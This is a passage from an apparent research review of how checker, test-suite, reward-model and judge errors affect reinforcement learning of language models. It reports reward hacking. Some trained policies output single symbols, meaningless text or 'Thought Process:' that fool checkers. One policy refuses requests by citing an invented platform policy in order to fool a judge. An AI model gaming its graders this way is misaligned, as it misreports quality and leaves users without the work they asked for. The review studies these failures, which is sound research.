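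Wrong acceptances are rarer, but a numerical tolerance can cause them. One checker in *Where the Verifier Fails* accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. It would therefore accept 10,001 for a counting problem whose correct answer is 10,000.

### Measured error rates

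Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the reference, and they agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted. The first four datasets are mathematical and the last covers general science.

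| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers the three checkers accepted were correct, so most of their errors were rejections of correct answers. VERL's checker mostly compares text, while the other two interpret mathematical notation, which probably explains the gap between them. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the problems whose answers are complicated to write.

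In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin measured wrong rejections without using any model's answers. The audit took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is certainly an error, so the test needs no trusted grader. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. Counting all 31,266 rewrites for every checker changes the ranking:

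| Checker | Accepted, of rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Cascade of text, number and algebra comparisons | 87.3% | 87% |
| Text comparison from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 87% |

The text comparison came first partly because the audit did not count sets and unreduced fractions against it, though it rejects all of them. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. It returned no verdict on about 13% of them, however, and a training program would probably score those as 0.

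Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections by Math-Verify's default setting, but they also made up half of the rewrites. The checker rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5% of the time, against 37.2% for spaces and punctuation). The audit therefore identifies the forms a checker mishandles but doesn't measure how often a policy will write them. As a result, Math-Verify can do worse than a text comparison in the audit and still do better than VERL's checker on a real model's answers.

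*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 that they judged correct found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference answer.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not of correct answers, so it is not the false-negative rate. The answers came from four attempts at each of more than 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted most of the remaining attempts, it wrongly rejected roughly one in ten correct answers, similar to the rate for the mathematical datasets in the first table.

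### Letting a model recheck the rejections

One remedy is to keep a rule-based checker's acceptances, which are usually right, and have a language model reconsider only its rejections. The model sees the reference answer, so it only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem. Because this hybrid can only turn rejections into acceptances, it removes false negatives but adds some false positives. The policy can also exploit any pattern that fools the language model.

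Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty, first with Math-Verify alone and then with each of three models as the second checker. The three models have about 1.5 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary reasoning model not trained for checking, another was a copy of that model they had fine-tuned for checking, and the third was general-verifier, which other researchers had trained for checking. The table shows each checker's precision and recall on fixed answers to DeepScaleR problems, alongside the policy's accuracy after training on three datasets.

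| Checker | Precision, fixed answers | Recall, fixed answers | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| With the untrained model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3% | not run | not run |
| With general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
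| With the fine-tuned model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The two mathematical columns give averages over six benchmarks, and the last column gives results on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of one run.

Rechecking with the untrained model or general-verifier raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, which is stronger evidence than any single gain, since one gain of this size could be luck. The 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, for example, are only seven questions. The largest gain came on the science data, where Math-Verify has the lowest recall. Using the untrained model lengthened training by 25.7%, but the policy trained with Math-Verify alone did not catch up when it trained for longer.

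#### TinyV

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a second checker that needs less compute, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 159,000 answers, half of them correct. TinyV gives its verdict without reasoning first, and it added only 6% overhead to training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies on 5,000 problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV rechecking the answers Prime Verifier rejected.

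| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check with rules. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The second figure depends largely on about four AMC problems.

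The choice of grader may hide part of the benefit on the three benchmarks other than HardVerify-Math. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier graded the others, so a correct answer in a form its rules could not parse was marked wrong. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues selected training problems on which Prime Verifier was known to reject correct answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

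### A more accurate checker that training exploited

Fine-tuning improved the small reasoning model as a checker, but the fine-tuned model was the worst of the three second checkers when used as a reward. On answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the model's average recall across four datasets from 49% to 62% and its average precision from 68% to 73%.

On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse. The same thing happened at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science data.

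The fine-tuning examples may explain why. They came from a capable model's attempts at 1,000 problems, and such a model rarely answers with a lone bracket. The accuracy test also used ordinary answers, so neither the fine-tuning examples nor the test answers closely resembled what the policy eventually wrote.

Huang and colleagues then attacked the checkers directly by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for three of these kinds.

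| Checker | Misleading opening phrase | Single or empty symbol | Meaningless text | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | no |
| Fine-tuned model | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | yes |
| general-verifier | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | no |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | no |

The attack results do not predict the training results well. The untrained checker was almost as easy to fool with a symbol as the fine-tuned one, and twice as easy to fool with meaningless text, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find its loopholes. But every run started from the same policy, and that policy found loopholes in the fine-tuned checker, so chance or some detail of the checkers probably mattered too.

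Huang and colleagues recommend checkers that give a verdict directly, such as xVerify, over those that write out their reasoning first, because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning. In a run with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout. The attack results support this recommendation more clearly than the training runs do, since two of the three reasoning checkers also were not exploited in training.

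### Why a large gain in accuracy can be a small gain in training

*xVerify* (2025) describes a family of checkers trained on long answers to difficult questions, with labels from GPT-4o and human annotators. When judging fixed answers, even the smallest checker, with half a billion parameters, beat every other method tested except GPT-4o. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

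Part of the explanation is that comparisons of checkers often concentrate on difficult cases, while training uses all cases. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify missed only 6.5% of correct answers. The untrained model recovered about half of these, which raised recall by 3.3 points. If the errors were random, J would rise by at most 3.3 points and learning would be about 4% faster.

The policy also learns to avoid the forms its checker rejects, as it did in the arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add the answer box Math-Verify looks for. A better checker then saves only the steps the policy would have spent learning the format.

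Adaptation does not help if the policy never writes a form that the checker accepts, because the group then provides no training signal. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% for their language model graders. Rechecking lets the policy learn from problems where the checker had rejected every correct answer. This would explain why the gains from rechecking can exceed the 4% suggested by the theory of random errors, and why TinyV helped most on questions with hard-to-read answers.

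Small average gains in accuracy can also come with new exploitable errors, as with the fine-tuned checker. Researchers usually measure accuracy on answers from a model other than the one being trained. For example, the DeepScaleR figures are based on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, which solves different problems from the 7-billion-parameter policy and writes its answers differently.

#### Checkers of graded accuracy

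Accuracy on fixed answers still matters when the differences are large. Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for checkers that are given a reference answer, and trained policies against checkers with different scores on it. Gupta and Joshi report that checkers with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

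Random errors would not explain the harm, because a checker with 81% accuracy and equal error rates would have a J of 0.62, which should only slow learning. Either the errors were systematic, or the checkers were much less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark. The result therefore supports using accuracy to exclude poor checkers, but it gives no reason to expect that a checker with 97% accuracy will train a better policy than one with 95%.

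### Better rules and easier answers

Developers can also repair a checker's rules. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, found that version 0.7.0 of Math-Verify handled units, percentages, degrees, constants such as π and small differences in numerical precision poorly. They replaced it with a cascade of checks and hand-written fixes for particular cases. Training went better with the new checker in their comparison, but they give no error rates for either checker, so readers cannot tie the result to a particular gain in checker accuracy.

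Li and colleagues also argue that wrong rejections make a policy verbose, because it learns to revise solutions that were already right. Their evidence is that their 32-billion-parameter model writes shorter correct answers than Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. However, the two models differ in their training data, and Li and colleagues penalised repetition and limited response length early in training, so any of these could have shortened the answers.

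Before training, they removed many of the problems that are hard to check with rules, including proofs and any problem whose reference answer was longer than 20 characters. Together with filters for duplicates and difficulty, this cut about a million candidate problems to 62,000. Removing hard-to-check problems reduces false negatives without changing the checker, but the policy isn't trained on the excluded kinds of problem.

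Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of problems, using Prime Verifier as the reward for both. The model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on problems with easily checked answers, and 58.6% after training on problems with harder-to-check ones. The two sets may differ in other ways, but the model evidently learned something useful from the harder-to-check set even though the verifier wrongly rejected some correct answers.

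### How incomplete tests accept wrong programs

Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3], [4, 9] and [5]. A program that returns the last number in the list passes all three tests. It would fail a fourth test that used [7, 2].

Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of such gaps. Expanding the tests of HumanEval 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests. Repairing a test suite can also introduce errors, since 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote for such tasks rejected the correct fix.

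These figures describe the tests. They leave open whether a policy trained on weak tests learns to write wrong programs.

### Training on leaky and hardened tests

Zhang addressed this question in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with an analysis plan registered before training began. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original "leaky" tests, about three per task. Another five used "hardened" tests from the MBPP+ extension, about 105 per task. Everything else stayed the same. Zhang then scored all the policies on 292 new tasks with the larger test suites.

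Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the leaky tests. On the new tasks, the policies trained with the leaky tests scored 0.2 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 points higher to 0.7 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the result met that standard. The higher training reward therefore reflected easier tests rather than better programming.

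However, this standard is lenient for this experiment because training improved accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A loss near the top of the interval would cancel about a third of that gain. The result rules out serious damage to a small model in a short run, but the loss could still be a substantial share of the gain from training.

#### Why the leak did so little harm

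About 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the leaky tests failed the hardened ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the main experiment and judged 48% to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed because of a flaw in the hardened tests, a disputed convention, an invalid input or a time limit. Counting every failure as a wrong program would therefore have roughly doubled the number of programs considered wrong.

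The errors were also concentrated in 77 tasks with known leaks, where 46% of rewarded programs failed the hardened tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Most groups of rollouts thus gave the policy a sound comparison. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. Wrong programs received all the positive advantage only in those groups.

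The models also had no single trick to learn. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the leaky tests rewarded. That may be why these mistakes did not spread during training, whereas the injected triggers did.

Developers can identify tasks whose tests accept wrong programs before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This share predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

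### What else changes with the checker

Replacing a checker changes both the accuracy of the feedback and the weight that GRPO gives each answer. If the old checker accepted one answer in a group of eight and the new one accepts three, the weight of the answer that both accepted falls from +2.65 to +1.29.

Checkers can also differ in the information they receive. Huang and colleagues showed the question to their fine-tuned checkers, but gave the untrained one only the two answers to compare. A difference between those runs could therefore come from the prompt as well as the fine-tuning.

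Changing a test suite may change which programs count as correct, as well as how strict the check is. In Zhang's study, the hardened suite replaced the original tests instead of adding to them, and for 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks the two suites had no test in common. The hardened suite was stricter overall, but it also passed some programs that failed the original suite (1.4% of those rewarded).

The final evaluation can also favour one of the runs being compared, because a policy learns to write what its own checker accepts. Prime Verifier's grading may have had this effect in the TinyV comparison. Zhang scored new tasks with the kind of tests that had rewarded the hardened runs, and the leaky runs still came within 0.2 points of them. For the two other model families, Zhang rescored the new tasks by requiring programs to pass both suites, which changed the gap between the runs by at most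 about 0.1 points.

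## Training against judges and reward models of different capability

Answer checkers and test suites need a reference answer or a way to run the output. For open-ended requests, such as a question about symptoms, developers often have neither, so they train against a judge or reward model instead. The quality of the feedback then depends on how capable that model is. Researchers have varied this capability by changing the model's size, its training data and whether it reasons before scoring.

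Such tasks also lack correct verdicts for grading the trained policy, so most of these experiments treat a larger model's verdicts as correct.

### A large reward model as the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model ranked 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these rankings. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

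The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. The fitted formulas are

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

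reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes how much the gold score initially gains per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000.

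#### What a larger proxy changes

In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit proxy reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. So small and large proxies start out about equally useful for training the policy, but small ones become unreliable sooner.

When α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain in gold score by about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79. The peak also moves from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, and training achieves the full gain only if it stops there.

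Gao and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of the gold score to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score but never falls. The gold score falls only if the relation between the two scores changes as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data but not beyond a certain length. These two cases correspond to random errors, which slow learning, and errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

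More training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size, and training on the same comparisons four times did not improve them. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether that error is due to their size or their training data. If this were generally true, developers could choose a reward model by its error on a fixed test set.

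A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would. Collecting fresh data for a new proxy during training should help more. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds β · d · log k to the gold score. This result is calculated from the formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

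*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It varies M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, and finds that a formula based on √(log M) fits well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. Increasing M 500-fold raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Both experiments use a reward model, the gold model, as the ground truth. If the gold model has a weakness and the proxy learns it, a policy that exploits that weakness will appear to have improved.

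### Two judges that predict test results

This problem doesn't arise with code, because running the tests shows whether the judge was right. Besides their flip experiments, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems using a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. They scored the policy by running the tests, and its score before training was 0.487.

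| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

At their best checkpoints, the policy trained with the larger judge achieved 93% of the gain from real tests, and the policy trained with the smaller judge achieved 53%. The smaller judge also hurt training more than frequent random errors did, since the same policy still scored about 0.81 late in training with verdicts flipped in 40% of groups.

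Under the smaller judge, the policy's performance peaked early and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision. Precision also falls when a policy gets worse, so the smaller judge's lower precision may be partly a result of the failed training as well as a cause.

The difference in scores is large, but each judge had only one run. Besides the obvious difference in size, the judges came from different Qwen3 releases, and the surviving records do not show whether both runs treated responses without code the same way.

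### Weak and strong judges with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions that the drug can cause drowsiness", each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. All other settings were the same.

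A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the policies. A second measure, the exploitation rate, is based on the criteria that the training judge counted as met at each checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier. It is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
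|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly counted as met | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly counted as unmet | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no rise | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no rise |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the two error figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but in each column these figures and the agreement rate add up to 100%. The error figures are therefore shares of all verdicts, and calculating Youden's J from them also requires knowing how many criteria the responses actually met.

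With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The rise in the exploitation rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because even random errors at a constant rate would make up a growing share of new credits once the policy stopped making real progress. But random errors would not make the policy worse, and its score fell on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and the policy had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each configuration had a single run.

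The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or only touched on the right topic. In a longer run, the policy could still have learned to exploit the strong judge's mistakes.

#### Detecting the peak without a stronger judge

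The panel is too expensive for routine monitoring, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and compared the probability the policy assigned to each response with and without the rubric in the prompt. If training has taught the policy to satisfy the rubric, adding it to the prompt should change these probabilities little.

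In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the training reward never indicated when to stop. These results are consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that rewards alone cannot reveal exploitation, because the comparison uses the rubric's content as well as the verdicts.

#### What a better judge cannot fix

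A more capable judge applies the rubric more accurately, but the rubric may leave out something important. When a policy was trained with the strong medical judge, panel models using the rubric preferred its answer to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

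About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by writing longer answers with more claims. The stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

These comparisons depend on the panel, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Using three models protects against errors less than it seems to, because models make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

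### Why accuracy is an incomplete measure

Lv and colleagues tested the effect of reward model accuracy more directly by saving one reward model at three points in its training, when it ranked 65%, 75% and 85% of held-out pairs correctly. The reward model and the policy both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the prompts were open-ended requests for help. They trained a policy for 200 steps with each saved version, then used GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers to 200 prompts.

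The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4 percentage points, or about eight prompts, which could easily be chance. The same policy beat the one trained with the 65% model by 25 points. As with the answer checkers, accuracy was enough to tell a bad verifier from the others, but not to clearly separate the two better ones.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that, in experiments on long answers to questions, policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than policies trained with highly accurate ones. Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart a reward model's scores are.

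*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distance between the scores also matters. The paper measures this distance by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's responses to one prompt. In the following example, the policy gives each of three replies a third of the time.

| Reply | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
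|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong. But A's scores are so close together that they barely change the policy. The simplest form of reinforcement learning adjusts each reply's probability in proportion to its score minus the average. Under this method, true quality initially rises 17.5 times as fast with model B as with model A.

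Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. That second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response.

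Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may distinguish well between a weak policy's answers, which vary in quality, yet give nearly the same score to every answer from a stronger policy. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another.

High variance alone does not make a verifier useful. A verifier that accepts answers by coin flip has the highest possible variance for rewards of 0 and 1, but a J of 0. It is unclear how much the argument applies to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. In the example, this division removes B's advantage and makes A about 25% faster. Razin and colleagues still report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory, and that its implications extend to GRPO.

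The runs by Lv and colleagues give the theory mixed support. Their less accurate reward models also had lower variance (0.19, 0.12 and 0.07), so either low accuracy or low variance could explain why the 65% model did badly. They then added a small bonus for stock reasoning phrases whenever the reward model gave a low score. This reduced the 65% model's deficit from 25 points to 8, although the variance fell slightly. However, they measured variance over a whole validation set, whereas the theory concerns variance among responses to the same prompt.

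### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were first trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

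Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason eventually exploited it. The training reward approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's score fell. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger judge delayed the decline and led to a higher peak in the gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline.

The gold judge's score kept rising during training against the reasoning judges. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set. The agreement measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance (100 is perfect agreement).

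| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, not taught by the gold judge | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
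| 8B, reasoning, not taught by the gold judge | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |

Agreement on fixed responses did not predict the outcome of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it failed, while policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did well according to the gold judge. Policies also failed when trained with two other judges whose agreement was almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's. This counts against the suggestion that reward models with equal error on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well.

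Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for about 43, 200 or 980 tokens before scoring. Policies trained against the version with the shortest reasoning exploited it most severely, and those trained against the version with the longest reasoning got the highest gold scores.

#### The policy that fooled the gold judge

The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got high gold scores without answering the prompts. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited such essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy text that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected.

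The gold judge gave these responses high scores. It still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this trick. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared two responses at a time developed a similar trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

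The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning judges train better policies. A likely explanation for the table is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one fools the other. This would also explain why reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning led to ordinary exploitation, since the policy found tricks that fooled only the training judge and the gold judge scored them low.

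It also shows how an evaluation can fail when it uses a model's judgment in place of ground truth. If the researchers had relied on scores, they would have reported that the method worked. This problem does not affect the earlier ScalePRM result, in which policies learned more from verifiers that reasoned, because its final test used math problems with known answers.

### When the verifier is weaker than the policy

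As policies improve, developers may have to train them with verifiers that could not solve the same problems. Whether this works depends partly on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. A judge can check whether a reply mentions drowsiness without knowing any medicine, but it may have to work through a long derivation itself to find a subtle mistake.

The evidence from mathematics is discouraging. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong one's. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions from both, its J would be 0.63 for the weak model and 0.12 for the strong one. By the theory of random errors, a policy that improved from the weak model's level to the strong one's would then learn about five times more slowly per update than at the start. The judge's remaining errors would also probably not be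 random.

Verifiers without reference answers also reject more correct solutions on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If it also accepts most wrong solutions to hard problems, J could reach zero on those problems, and training would make no progress on the problems the policy has yet to learn. But these figures come from fixed sets of solutions, and no experiment has measured how they change during training as the policy becomes more capable than its judge.

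Training experiments that varied the policy's size found less of a problem. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, including the original, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

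These results do not contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. The tasks were general requests and rubric criteria, which a judge can often assess without solving a problem. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini, so the model may not be weaker than the 32-billion-parameter policy. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

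A policy can learn to fool a verifier stronger than itself, as an 8-billion-parameter policy did with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Larger judges are also not always harder to fool with worthless answers. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

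#### Training solutions that a small verifier can check

Developers can also train the policy to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They alternated between training a small verifier and training a larger policy, the prover. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In its "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They then trained the next verifier on both kinds of solution.

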